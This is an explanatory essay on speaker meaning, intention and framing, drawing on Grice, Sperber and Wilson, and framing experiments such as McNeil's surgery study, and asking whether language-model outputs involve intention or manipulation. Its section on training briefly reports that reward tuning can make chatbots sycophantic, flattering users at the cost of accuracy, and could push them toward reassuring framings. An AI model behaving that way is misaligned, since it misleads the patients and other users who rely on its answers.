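# Intention and Selection in Language Model Outputs and in Human Communication

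## The question and the terms it needs

Speakers choose what to mention, what to leave out and how to phrase what they say, and listeners usually take those choices as a sign of what the speaker intends. Much of the philosophy of language since the 1950s starts from this link. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce text that mentions some facts, omits others and slants the ones it includes. This text results from a long numerical process in which developers fit the model to human writing and then to scores for its answers. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether anything in that process counts as intention. They also disagree about what follows from the answer, such as whether a model's sentences have their ordinary meaning and whether a model can manipulate its readers.

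### One sentence from four sources

Suppose a patient considering an operation could be told either that 90% of people survive it or that 10% die of it. Each statement implies the other. The patient hears the survival figure and agrees to the operation, but would have hesitated on hearing the death figure.

The sentence could have come from a surgeon who wants the patient to consent and picks the survival figure because she knows it reassures people. It could have come from a surgeon who has quoted survival to every patient for twenty years because his teachers did, and who has no view on what this patient should do. It could have come from a printed leaflet, worded by a hospital committee that never met the patient. Or it could have come from a chatbot the patient used at home, which nobody at the company that runs it had instructed to mention survival rather than death. Millions of patients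 regularly ask chatbots for medical advice, according to *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led test of 888 chatbot answers.

Medical researchers have studied this example. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. All three groups found surgery more attractive when told the chances of living than when told the chances of dying. Macchi and Zulato (2021) report in *Numbers do not add up!* that, overall, 75% chose surgery under the survival wording and 58% under the mortality wording. In *Describing treatment effects to patients*, a later systematic review that included 40 experiments, people were about one and a half times as likely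 to prefer surgery when they read about survival rather than mortality.

Some of this effect may be misunderstanding. McNeil's mortality text gave running totals: of 100 people having surgery, 10 die during treatment, 32 have died by one year and 66 by five years. Many readers add these up and get 108 deaths among 100 patients, because they expect each figure to add new information, as it would from a cooperative speaker. When Macchi and Zulato gave the original wording to 150 students in Milan, 81.3% chose surgery in the survival version and 20.0% in the mortality version. For half of a further 180 students, they rewrote the text so that it gave only the additional deaths at each stage or described the survivors as a subset of the previous group. The gap nearly disappeared, with 73.3% choosing surgery in one version and 71.1% in the other.

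This explanation does not apply to a bare "90% survive", which contains no running totals. Psychologists call this simple case attribute framing, where a single feature gets either a positive or a negative label. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* reports that the effect looks robust across the literature, though its author knew of no meta-analysis that measured the effect's overall size. Some clinicians interviewed for *Ethical Management of Elective Surgery Waiting Lists* remarked that patients find a 10% risk of complications harder to accept than a 90% chance of avoiding them. The example requires only that the choice of label can sway some patients.

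The words and their effect are the same in all four cases, but the cases differ in at least one way, which is what each source would have done in other circumstances. The surgeon who wants consent would have quoted the death rate if she had wanted a refusal. The surgeon with the fixed habit would have quoted the survival rate regardless, and the leaflet reads the same to everybody. Only testing can show how the chatbot's wording would have changed for a patient who sounded frightened or eager, and the result may not apply to the next model.

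The cases also differ in practice. A patient who learns that the surgeon was trying to get consent has a reason to ask for the other figure and perhaps a second opinion. A hospital that dislikes the wording can reprimand one surgeon, retrain the other and reprint the leaflet. If the wording came from the chatbot, the hospital would have to go to the developer, who may be unable to identify any point at which someone chose the survival figure.

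### Sentence meaning and speaker meaning

Sentence meaning is the meaning a sentence has by the conventions of its language, whoever produces it. Speaker meaning is what someone means by an utterance on a particular occasion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* illustrates the difference with "Can you pass the salt?" The sentence is a question about the hearer's abilities, but the person who utters it at dinner means that the hearer should pass the salt. Speaker meaning doesn't require a sentence. Someone who answers "How are you feeling?" by pulling a bottle of aspirin from her handbag means that she feels unwell, though no convention of English gives the bottle that meaning.

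If the sentence about the operation means anything in all four cases, it has the same sentence meaning in each. Both surgeons also mean by it that 90% of people survive. One would naturally attribute any speaker meaning in the leaflet to the committee. People disagree about the chatbot, partly because of how philosophers explain speaker meaning. Paul Grice proposed in 1957 that speaker meaning rests on a communicative intention, which is an intention to affect an audience's mind partly by getting the audience to recognise that very intention.

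The surgeon who wants consent openly intends the patient to believe that 90% survive. She also intends the reassuring label to tip the decision, and she may well hope that the patient does not notice. Because meaning something requires being open about the intention, this hidden aim is not part of what she means, even though it explains why she spoke as she did. Grice's example is a man who leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene so that the detective will suspect its owner. He intends the detective to form a belief, but it seems wrong to say that he means anything by the handkerchief, since the trick depends on the detective not knowing who put it there.

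### Content selection and framing

Content selection concerns which facts a text includes and which it leaves out. Framing is presenting the same facts so that some aspects stand out and the wording favours one reading or judgement. McNeil's figures illustrate both. Of 100 people who have the surgery, 90 survive the treatment itself but only 34 are alive after five years. A doctor who mentions only the 90 has made a selection, and the patient cannot work out the 34 from it. Saying "66 will have died" instead of "34 will have survived" changes the frame, but the patient can still calculate either number by subtracting the other from 100.

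Some writers count selection as part of framing. Robert Entman's definition, quoted in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, covers both the choice of certain aspects of a situation and the prominence a text gives them. Separating the two is useful because an omission calls for more information, while a slanted frame may call only for a second wording of the same information. Engineers who build text-generating software have long treated selection as a separate task. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) lists content determination, which means choosing what to include, as the first step and notes that the choice may depend on whether the text should inform or convince the reader.

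Both terms describe features of a text, whether or not anyone chose them. Some frame is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that a physician has to give the outcome as a survival rate or a fatality rate, and one who gives both must still put one first. A frame alone is therefore weak evidence that somebody was trying to steer the patient.

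### How a language model arrives at a sentence

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next "token", which is a word or part of a word. The program picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. After "Of every 100 people who have this operation, 90", a well-trained model would give "survive" a high probability and "giraffe" almost none. The program produces a whole answer to a patient this way.

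The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers inside the model, which developers set by training. In pretraining, they run the model on enormous amounts of human writing and gradually adjust the numbers so that the model gives a higher probability to the word the author wrote next. A pretrained model can continue text in many styles, including those of the surgeon and the leaflet.

Developers then tune the model on rewards. In the best-known method, people compare alternative answers and mark which they prefer. Developers train a separate program, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. They also use rewards that need no human judge, such as a check on whether code runs correctly. Training keeps some of the model's dispositions and weakens others because of how their outputs scored,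 which can be called training selection.

If the people comparing answers tended to like reassuring ones, tuning could make "90% survive" more probable and "10% die" less probable, even though no rater had a view about operations and no engineer considered the sentence. A similar process seems to produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) describes sycophancy as an apparently natural side effect of training on what raters prefer.

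They contrast chatbots with older kinds of automatic text, such as a bank's form letter or a railway station sign that reports delays. Engineers built those systems step by step to put given data into words, so one can trace what the sign means back to what its designers intended it to convey. This is derived intentionality, a meaning or purpose that a thing has only because people gave it one. The leaflet's meaning is derived in the same way. A chatbot generally has no such data to put into words, and its designers did not decide which facts it would mention or how it would word them.

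### Four questions

Discussions of chatbots tend to conflate four questions: whether the text means anything, whether the model means anything by it, whether the model selects and frames, and whether the model can manipulate. A person who objects that a chatbot "only predicts words" might be answering any of them.

The meaning of the text is the narrowest of these. Stone and Stojnić argue that when Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the result is a true English sentence, and they set aside whether Claude means anything by it. They argue partly from human slips. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but accidentally says "rats" has said something false and would lose the point in a quiz, though he never meant to say anything about rats. Whether this extends to machines is disputed. Emily Bender and her colleagues regard the meaning that readers find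 in model text as an illusion, while Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that ChatGPT uses language meaningfully and has beliefs and desires behind it. But the slip shows, at least for people, that a sentence can keep its meaning when the speaker meant something else. Showing that the chatbot's sentence about the operation is true would not show that the chatbot meant it.

Researchers can measure selection and framing, in the sense given above, without answering either question about meaning. They can give a model a document and compare its output with the original. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that models gave more attention to material near the beginning of the text they received and altered the text's framing. These findings would hold even if models never mean anything. The verb "select" does suggest a chooser, and someone may want to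 reserve it for cases where there is one. Whether a model qualifies is then a question about its intentions, which comparing texts cannot settle alone.

Manipulation differs from the other terms because it does not need language. A cafeteria manager who puts the salads at eye level to steer customers says nothing, and philosophers still debate whether she manipulates them. The man with the handkerchief influences the detective without meaning anything by it. Proving that a chatbot means nothing would therefore not show that it cannot manipulate. A chatbot that frames information is not necessarily manipulating either, since every doctor frames information too. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that the inevitability of some influence does not excuse manipulation, just as the inevitable jostling on a packed underground train does not excuse a passenger who uses the crush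 to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

The remaining dispute is about manipulation itself. Intention-based accounts require the manipulator to have some aim or attitude, while influence-based accounts define manipulation by the kind of influence exerted, regardless of the influencer's state of mind. The surgeon who wants consent could count as a manipulator on either view. Whether the chatbot counts as one depends on what goes on inside the model or, in some versions, how much care its designers took if the account is intention-based, and on how the survival figure influenced the patient if it is influence-based.

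## What it takes for a person to mean something

The surgeon who wants her patient's consent has several intentions when she says that 90% of people survive the operation, but only some of those intentions are part of what she means. *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) proposes a way to identify them.

Grice began by separating two senses of "mean", which he called natural and non-natural. If spots mean measles in the natural sense, then the patient has measles, and nobody means anything by the spots. Speaker meaning is non-natural. For example, three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, but the conductor who means this by ringing may be mistaken.

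Grice also rejected the idea that a sign means whatever it tends to make people believe. A man putting on a tail coat tends to make onlookers believe that he is going to a dance, but he doesn't mean anything by putting it on.

### Grice's three intentions

The planted handkerchief shows that intending to produce a belief is not enough, so Grice added that the speaker must intend the audience to recognise that intention. He thought this was still too weak because of cases like Herod presenting Salome with the head of John the Baptist. Herod intends Salome to believe that John is dead and to recognise that he intends this, but he has openly let her know it rather than told her.

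To find what was missing, Grice compared two ways of informing a man that his wife is too familiar with someone else: showing him a photograph of the pair, and drawing him a picture of the scene. The photograph would make the husband suspicious even if he had come across it by accident, so it hardly matters whether he realises that anyone wants him to believe something. The drawing will persuade him only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him, rather than as a doodle or a work of art. Grice concluded that the person informing the husband would mean something by the drawing but nothing by the photograph.

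The resulting analysis has three clauses. A speaker means something by an utterance if she intends:

1. the utterance to produce some response in an audience;
2. the audience to recognise that she intends this;
3. that recognition to be at least part of the audience's reason for responding.

The surgeon's remark works like the drawing. The patient cannot see the survival rate for himself, so he has to rely on the fact that she is telling him and on his trust in her.

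Grice argued that a deliberate frown satisfies the third clause. Recognising the intention may seem to add nothing, since people also conclude that someone is displeased from a spontaneous frown. But if onlookers know that a frown is deliberate, it will convince them only if they also think it is meant to convey displeasure, because otherwise they have no reason to conclude anything from it.

The response can be an action as well as a belief, as when a policeman waves at a car to stop it. In either case, Grice required that recognising the intention give the audience a reason for the response and not merely cause it. He imagined a person who blushes whenever he recognises a certain grunt as a request to blush. Grice thought the grunt would mean nothing, because the person cannot control his blushing. A hearer, by contrast, can refuse to believe what someone tells him.

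The analysis also excludes some of a speaker's purposes from what she means. If she gives a man information to get him to do something, what she wants him to do is not part of what she means, because whether he does it depends on the information and not on his recognising her intention to inform him. The surgeon's wish for consent would therefore not be part of what she means, even if she did not hide it.

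### Hidden intentions

According to the British Academy's *Paul Grice*, a memoir, Grice published the article only after "persistent bullying" by a colleague. The colleague was Peter Strawson, whose *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts* (1964) later described a man who satisfies all three clauses without trying to communicate. He arranges fake evidence for a claim, knowing that a woman is watching, but she doesn't know that he knows. She sees that the evidence is fake and that he wants her to believe the claim. She also thinks that he wouldn't want her to believe it unless it were true, so she believes it, as he planned. But she doesn't take him to be telling her anything. Strawson added a fourth intention, that the audience should recognise the speaker's second intention, and allowed that even this might not be enough.

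The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler example from Dennis Stampe. An employee playing bridge against his boss wants the boss to win, and wants the boss to know it, but an open signal would annoy the boss. When the employee gets a good hand, he gives a smile slightly different from a real smile of pleasure. He wants the boss to notice that the smile is fake and work out that the employee has a good hand and hopes to give it away, but not to realise that the employee wanted him to notice the fake.

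Stephen Schiffer showed that adding clauses does not solve the problem, because one can always construct a case with a deception one level higher. He replaced the series of clauses with the requirement that a speaker intend her intention to become mutual knowledge. For example, two people facing each other across a table with a candle on it both know that the candle is there, know that the other knows, know that the other knows that they know, and so on without end. Grice worried that this brought back the endless series. Schiffer thought the series was harmless, arguing that ordinary knowledge has one too, since someone who knows that Berlin is in Germany also knows that she knows it.

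Grice preferred simply to forbid hidden intentions. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish wondered why a theory of meaning should exclude these elaborate deceptions while allowing plain lies. One answer is that a liar hides his disbelief but openly wants his hearer to believe him, while the employee hides part of how he wants his boss to reach the belief.

Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Relevance*, objected that no speaker has infinitely many intentions and that mutual knowledge is psychologically implausible. They required only that the intention be "manifest", meaning that a person can perceive or infer it, whether or not they do. They also divided Grice's complex intention in two. The informative intention is to make certain things manifest to the audience. The communicative intention, in their narrower use of the term, is to make it mutually manifest that the speaker has this informative intention.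 If Mary says she had a sore throat last Christmas Eve and Peter doesn't believe her, her informative intention has failed, but Peter has understood her and she has communicated.

Sperber and Wilson also dropped Grice's third clause. In *Beyond Speaker's Meaning* (2015), they took up his example of a person who answers an invitation to play squash by displaying a bandaged leg. The bandage is some evidence that the person cannot play, and displaying it in reply is further evidence. The audience would rely less on the person's intention if the leg were in a plaster cast, and almost entirely on it if the person just said "I can't". Sperber and Wilson argue that a theory of communication should cover the whole range from showing to telling, because there is no sharp line between them. Much of their disagreement with Grice is about what should be called "meaning", since they agree with him that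 it would be odd to say that Herod meant that John was dead.

### What openness changes

Sperber and Wilson use an example to show why it matters whether an intention is open. Mary wants Peter to mend her hair-drier but doesn't want to ask. She takes it apart and leaves the pieces lying around, expecting him to realise that she has staged the scene to let him know she needs help. She doesn't expect him to realise that she planned for him to work this out. Because she hasn't made her wish mutually manifest, she owes him nothing if he mends the hair-drier, and he hasn't refused her if he doesn't.

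Showing an intention openly can also let the audience draw a stronger conclusion. Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, compare a guest who leaves her empty glass where her host will see it with one who waves it at him. If the host merely notices the glass, he can conclude that she might like a drink, but if she waves it, he can usually conclude that she would like one.

These repairs exclude much deliberate influence from full communication, including Mary's staging, the employee's smile and the glass left in view, though such influence is no less deliberate or effective for being excluded. One remark can also involve both kinds of influence. The surgeon's patient can question or disbelieve the survival figure, but he can't question the surgeon's reason for choosing the label in the same way, because she keeps it hidden. So showing that a speaker meant what she said does not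 settle whether she was also steering her hearer.

### Intentions, goals and preferences

All these accounts use the word "intend", which can cover anything from a fixed plan to a vague wish. The philosopher Michael Bratman regards an intention as a commitment, whereas a preference is only one consideration among others and doesn't by itself settle what to do. A surgeon may want both to reassure her patients and to be blunt with them, and she can keep weighing these preferences. Once she intends to quote the survival rate, she stops deliberating unless something new comes up, works out how to phrase the figure, and rules out options that would conflict with quoting it.

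Bratman's best-known example shows that someone can aim at a result without intending it. Pavese and Radulescu, in *Meaning without Gricean Intentions*, describe a version in which Jenny plays a video game with two targets. She wins if she hits exactly one and loses if she hits both. Because each is hard to hit, her best strategy is to fire at both at once. Suppose she hits the left one. She hit it intentionally, but it seems wrong to say that she intended to hit that target in particular. If she had, then by the same reasoning she would have intended to hit the right one too, and so would have been planning to hit both and lose.

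The last step relies on a principle called agglomeration, which says that a rational person who intends to do each of two things must also intend to do both. Preferences carry no such requirement. Pavese and Radulescu note that the principle is controversial. One proposed counterexample is a traveller who intends to visit each of twenty cathedrals but, knowing that she cannot afford them all, intends not to visit all twenty. Regardless of the principle, they find it intuitive that Jenny did not intend to hit either target in particular. If Bratman is right, showing that someone's behaviour is directed at a result does not show that they intended it.

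Pavese and Radulescu use the example against Grice. In their story, citizens and priests speak unrelated languages, and neither group may learn the other's. A citizen who has secretly learned the priests' language is robbing a monastery in the dark and needs directions to his escape route. By coincidence, the same string of sounds means "Where is the library entrance?" in the priests' language and "Which way is the chapel?" in the citizens' language. Either answer would help him. He says the sounds to a stranger, who turns out to be a priest and tells him the way to the library. The thief seems to have asked about the library, although he did not intend to ask that question in particular and would not have wanted the priest to know what he did intend.

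A defender of Grice could say that the thief had conditional intentions, such as an intention to ask about the library if the stranger was a priest. Pavese and Radulescu reply that the priest would then attribute to the thief an unconditional intention he didn't have, whereas Grice's analysis requires the hearer to recognise an intention the speaker does have. The example is strange and depends on readers sharing the intuition that the thief asked about the library. If they do, it casts doubt on whether the content of a speaker's intention must closely match what the speaker means. But the thief still has an elaborate plan for getting information out of the stranger, so the example gives little support to the idea that a speaker could mean something with no intentions at all.

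### Does the analysis require too much?

Ruth Millikan and others have objected that ordinary talk is too automatic to fit Grice's analysis. Someone who calls out that coffee is ready does not seem to think about her hearer's beliefs, let alone his beliefs about her intentions.

Grice had partly anticipated this. He denied that he was filling our conversations "with armies of complicated psychological occurrences", and accepted that speakers rarely spell out their intentions, even to themselves. We normally assume that people intend to convey what their words usually convey, just as we assume they intend the normal consequences of their actions. Context settles many remaining doubts. For example, a man who calls for a pump at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. Even an explicit plan does not settle what a speaker means, since someone who has announced that she will use a familiar word in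 a new sense may slip back into the old one.

Bart Geurts and Paula Rubio-Fernandez defend Grice's analysis by distinguishing what a system does from how it does it. Two calculators can both double a number, one by adding it to itself and the other by multiplying it by two. On this view, Grice described what speakers and hearers achieve and left the mental processes to psychologists. They add that introspection cannot refute him, because much reasoning about other minds may be unconscious. Sperber and Wilson take a more psychological approach in *Pragmatics, Modularity and Mind-reading*, holding that we always understand speech by working out the speaker's mental states, but not simply by applying our general ability to read minds. Their later work describes a specialised procedure for it.

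The speaker's side is harder to defend this way. People can tacitly believe things they have never thought about, such as that 98.124 is larger than 98. Perhaps speakers also have tacit communicative intentions, which they would acknowledge if asked. Millikan answers that a state can help to produce an utterance only if the speaker's brain actually represents it, and that most communicative intentions are ones we could form on reflection but don't use. Millikan and a defender of tacit intentions can agree about what a speaker would say if asked and still disagree about whether she had the intention when she spoke.

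Young children raise a related problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that infants communicate flexibly soon after their first birthday but usually show an understanding of false beliefs only between three and a half and four. Deaf children born to hearing parents are late both to learn words for mental states and to reason about other people's minds, and their reasoning improves once they have the words. This suggests that language helps children understand minds, whereas Grice's analysis seems to require that understanding before a child can mean something. Other researchers report that infants respond to people's mental states before they can speak, and the question of which comes first remains open.

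Richard Moore responds by weakening the conditions. A child who points at a toy needs to address someone and want a response. The adult still responds partly because she recognises that the child is addressing her, but Moore drops the third clause's requirement that the child intend this recognition to be part of the adult's reason.

### Accounts that require less

Some adult speech also lacks the intentions that Grice described. A person writing in a private diary may intend no effect on any reader, and a station announcer may not care whether any passenger believes that the London train leaves at four. Both still seem to mean something. Defenders of Grice have replied that the diarist has a possible future reader in mind, or that such cases count as meaning only in an extended sense that depends on the normal one. William Alston doubted that an extended sense could account for all the counterexamples.

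For Wayne Davis and Mitchell Green, to mean something is, roughly, to express a state of mind openly, by deliberately making the thought or commitment available to anyone who might notice. The speaker need not intend to affect an audience, so a diarist can mean what she writes. Planting a handkerchief as evidence doesn't count as meaning something, because it does not openly express anything. These accounts still require a speaker who has something to express and chooses to express it.

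Millikan's own account explains meaning without appealing to communicative intentions in most cases. It relies instead on what she calls proper function, which is whatever a word or grammatical form does that explains why people keep using it. Speakers keep saying "dog" because the word has often enough directed hearers' attention to facts about dogs. They keep using imperatives because hearers comply often enough. A hearer can believe what someone says without considering the speaker's intentions. Millikan argues that people reason about each other's minds when they interrupt or exploit this automatic process. Her account is less suited to one-off signals such as the bottle of aspirin, which had no history of use as a message about how someone feels.

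Some acts depend on rules rather than on the speaker's intention. A poker player who says "check" at the right moment has checked, even if he intended to bet. Strawson pointed out that a jury foreman's "guilty" counts as a verdict because of legal procedure. He denied that all speech works like this, since someone can warn a skater that the ice is thin without following any convention beyond the meanings of the words.

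### A checklist

The table lists conditions that one could require any speaker to meet. Commitment is one way to interpret "intend" in the other conditions. Function is the only condition one can determine without considering the speaker's state of mind.

| Condition | Question to ask | Who requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Does the speaker intend a response from an audience? | Grice, Strawson and Schiffer; Sperber and Wilson ask only for an intention to make something manifest |
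| Recognition | Does the speaker intend the audience to recognise that intention? | Grice, Strawson, Schiffer, Sperber and Wilson |
| Reason | Does the speaker intend this recognition to be part of the audience's reason for responding? | Grice and Strawson; Sperber and Wilson drop it |
| Openness | Is the speaker open about how the audience is supposed to reach the response? | Strawson, Schiffer, Sperber and Wilson, and Grice in his later work |
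| Commitment | Has the speaker settled on the aim, so that it guides further planning and rules out conflicting options? | Anyone who understands intention as Bratman does |
| Expression | Is the speaker openly expressing a state of mind, with or without an audience? | Davis and Green |
| Function | Do people keep using these words because of what they do for speakers and hearers? | Millikan |

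## How people select and frame information

When the surgeon says "survive," her patient may learn something from the word or be swayed by it, even though her hidden reason for choosing it is not part of what she means. Psychologists and communication researchers have studied such choices for decades, mostly without asking what the speaker means. Their findings help show what hearers can learn from a speaker's choice of words and how much of that choice is deliberate.

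### Two senses of "frame"

In *Frame Analysis* (1974), the sociologist Erving Goffman used the word "frame" broadly, to mean the mental structures people use to make sense of what is going on around them. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who is puzzled to see a dozen children carrying strange packages into a neighbour's house, until the onlooker realises it is a birthday party. Nobody has told the onlooker anything, so a frame in this sense doesn't require a message or a speaker.

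*Framing* (Entman, 1993), which deals with messages and especially political news, defines framing as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more salient (noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience) in a text, in a way that promotes a particular understanding of the subject. A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. American news coverage of certain foreign civil wars during the cold war did all four. It presented the wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and commended US support for the other side.

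Entman thought that leaving something out could matter as much as including it. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American news covered two responses to Iraq: war soon, or sanctions with war probably later. Political elites argued about which was better, but they tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so the news left it out. A reader could have thought both sides were well represented without noticing that an option was missing.

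### The disease problem

Entman took his main illustration from psychology. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between two programmes described in terms of lives saved, and another chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths.

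| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | One-third probability that 600 people will be saved, two-thirds that nobody will | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | One-third probability that nobody will die, two-thirds that 600 people will | 22% | 78% |

Saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die, so the certain option is the same in both versions. The gamble is also the same, and it too saves 200 people on average. According to Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, a theory of how people choose under risk, the reversal occurs because people tend to avoid risks when they think about gains and take them when they think about losses.

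Many psychologists concluded that such choices are irrational. Sher and McKenzie's encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* traces this conclusion to description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same decision. Tversky and Kahneman considered the principle so basic that theorists usually assumed it without stating it.

One objection is that people may not understand the descriptions as equivalent. David Mandel proposed that people read the numbers as minimums, so that the options become "at least 200 people will be saved" and "at least 400 people will die". The wording about deaths then describes a worse programme. Mandel found that the framing effect disappeared when he added "exactly" but not "at least". Flusberg and colleagues note that other studies conflict with this result.

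### What hearers infer from an omission

The statement that 200 people will be saved leaves readers to work out what happens to the other 400. Grice offered a general account of how hearers deal with what speakers leave unsaid. He held that hearers assume speakers are cooperating, and that cooperative speakers follow certain maxims. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the conversation requires and no more. If a speaker seems to have said too little, the hearer looks for a reason. An implicature is something the speaker conveys without saying it, which hearers infer by assuming that the speaker is cooperative.

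The maxim gives a reason to doubt Mandel's proposal, since an official who expected more than 200 survivors should have said so. It explains other cases well, including an example from Flusberg and colleagues in which a friend asks a woman about her blind date. She pauses and says, "He was nice." The friend may conclude that there will be no second date, because the woman would have said something stronger if she had really liked him.

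People even draw conclusions about groups that the speaker hasn't mentioned. In one experiment, children and adults read about two invented groups, Zarpies and Gorps. They inferred that a Gorp would be bad at baking pizzas after reading that Zarpies are good at it, but not after reading that one particular Zarpie is good at it.

To infer anything from silence, a hearer has to assume that the speaker knew the missing fact and would have mentioned it. The woman certainly knows what she thought of her date, but a hospital receptionist who doesn't mention the five-year survival rate may not know it.

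The woman also expects her friend to notice what she left out, whereas other omissions work only if the hearer doesn't notice. Suppose a patient asks his surgeon whether he is likely to be alive in five years, and she replies truthfully that 90 of every 100 people survive the operation, without mentioning that, by McNeil's figures, 34 are alive after five years. If the patient assumes the surgeon has given him all the information his question requires, he will be far too optimistic. She has paltered, which means misleading someone with true statements. The word usually implies that the speaker does this on purpose.

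True statements can also mislead when the writer doesn't intend them to. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave 597 American adults a report about a study in which girls and boys performed equally well on maths tests. Half read that girls do just as well as boys, and the other half read that boys do just as well as girls. Both sentences are true if the groups are equal, but each treats the group named last as the standard. Participants then had to choose which group was naturally more skilled at maths.

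About 29% of participants did not cite any of these sentences when the researchers asked what had influenced their answer. Of these, 77% chose boys if they had read that girls do just as well as boys, compared with 35% if they had read that boys do just as well as girls. The gap was smaller among participants who did cite the sentences (51% and 29%), perhaps because some of them noticed the suggestion and rejected it.

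Participants could not answer that the groups were equally skilled, so these percentages probably overstate how many held a firm belief either way, but this does not explain the difference between the two versions. People who did better on a separate test of what such sentences imply were more likely to favour the group named last, which suggests that the effect comes partly from readers inferring what the sentence does not state. A writer who wanted to spread the stereotype could mislead readers with the true sentence about girls, though a writer who wanted to oppose it might well choose the same sentence.

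### What a choice of label reveals

In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued that logically equivalent descriptions can give a hearer different information. They called descriptions "information equivalent" if the hearer can learn nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. In their view, a framing effect is evidence of irrationality only if the descriptions are information equivalent.

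Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, explain why researchers may have missed this. Experimenters have to communicate a fact to people, just as a doctor has to tell a patient his chance of survival. The fact that she said "90% survive" is not logically equivalent to the fact that she said "10% die", and the patient may be able to draw different conclusions from it. Researchers may have missed this because the two statements are themselves logically equivalent. Anything that follows from one also follows from the other, so it seems both should lead to the same decision.

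What the patient can conclude depends on how speakers normally choose what to mention. According to Sher and McKenzie, speakers tend to mention an attribute when there is more of it than some reference point, such as its initial, usual or expected level. They tested this by asking people to roll a die six times and describe the outcome. Some dice had five black sides and one white, and others had one black and five white. The researchers had secretly weighted the dice so that the less common colour could come up often. When each colour came up three times, 83% of participants described the result in terms of black if black was the rarer colour on the die, compared with 36% if it was the more common one.

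Another experiment tested hearers. Participants had a full cup of water and an empty one, and the experimenter asked them to pour water from one into the other and then put either a "half-full" or a "half-empty" cup on a marked square. Those who heard "half-empty" were more likely to choose the cup that had started out full. When questioned afterwards, participants didn't realise what the experiment was testing.

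Labels can also reflect a speaker's general opinion. Sher and McKenzie described a research team to participants as either brilliant or hopeless, but gave the same proportion of successful projects in both cases. When asked to describe the team to a supervisor, participants were much more likely to give the success rate for the brilliant team and the failure rate for the hopeless one. Earlier research had found that people rate a team more highly when they read about its successes. If speakers normally choose labels this way, a supervisor who hears the success rate has some reason to think well of the team. Sher and McKenzie describe the label as a kind of implicit recommendation.

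These experiments did not establish that such inferences cause framing effects. A competing explanation is that words like "lean" and "survive" have pleasant associations that influence people's judgements. *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) tested whether inference plays a part by asking students to rate a basketball player's value from 0 to 10. The average rating was 4.93 when students read that he had made 40% of his shots and 3.42 when they read that he had missed 60%.

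A second set of students read one of the two descriptions and estimated how a typical player performs. Those who read "made" estimated on average that a typical player makes 42% of his shots, and those who read "missed" estimated 49%. The researchers then gave each estimate to another student, along with a description of the player that stated the percentages of shots he made and missed. These students all read the same description, but they rated the player at 5.50 if their estimate came from someone who had read "made" and at 4.46 if it came from someone who had read "missed".

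Associations cannot explain that difference, because everyone in the last group saw both labels. The inference is therefore enough to produce a framing effect. The experiment is weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary reading, because the researchers explicitly asked for the estimates and passed them on. The effect was also smaller than the original one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Associations may still contribute to ordinary framing effects.

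### How much a label should change a belief

An invented example shows how responding to a label can be rational. Suppose doctors say "survive" 80% of the time when an operation's survival rate is better than they expected and 40% of the time when it is worse, and say "die" the rest of the time. A patient doesn't know which is the case, so he considers the two equally likely.

Out of 100 such operations, 50 would have better rates than expected and 50 would have worse. Doctors would say "survive" about 40 of the better ones and 20 of the worse ones. If the patient hears "survive", the probability that the rate is better than expected is therefore 40 out of 60, or about 67%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

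P(better | "survive") = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67

If he hears "die", the probability that the rate is better than expected falls to 10 out of 40, or 25%. The statements "90% survive" and "10% die" give him the same survival rate, but the doctor's choice between them is also evidence of whether that rate is better than expected.

The result depends on how the doctor's wording varies with the facts. The surgeon with the fixed habit would say "survive" whether the rate was better or worse than expected, so a patient who knows about the habit should stay at 50%. The same is true of a surgeon who always says "survive" because she wants consent. A patient who mistakes either surgeon for a typical doctor may reason sensibly but will wrongly move to 67%.

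The theory also predicts that labels influence experts less, because experts have more prior knowledge. If the patient was already 95% sure that the rate was better than expected, hearing "survive" would raise this only to about 97%. In a second experiment, Leong and colleagues found a weaker effect among people who knew a lot about basketball, but self-reported knowledge had made no significant difference in their first.

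None of this shows that people respond to labels by the right amount. The patient can use the calculation to work out how far to revise one belief, but not how much that belief should affect his decision about surgery. Someone could be right to find "90% survive" more encouraging but let it encourage him far more than is justified.

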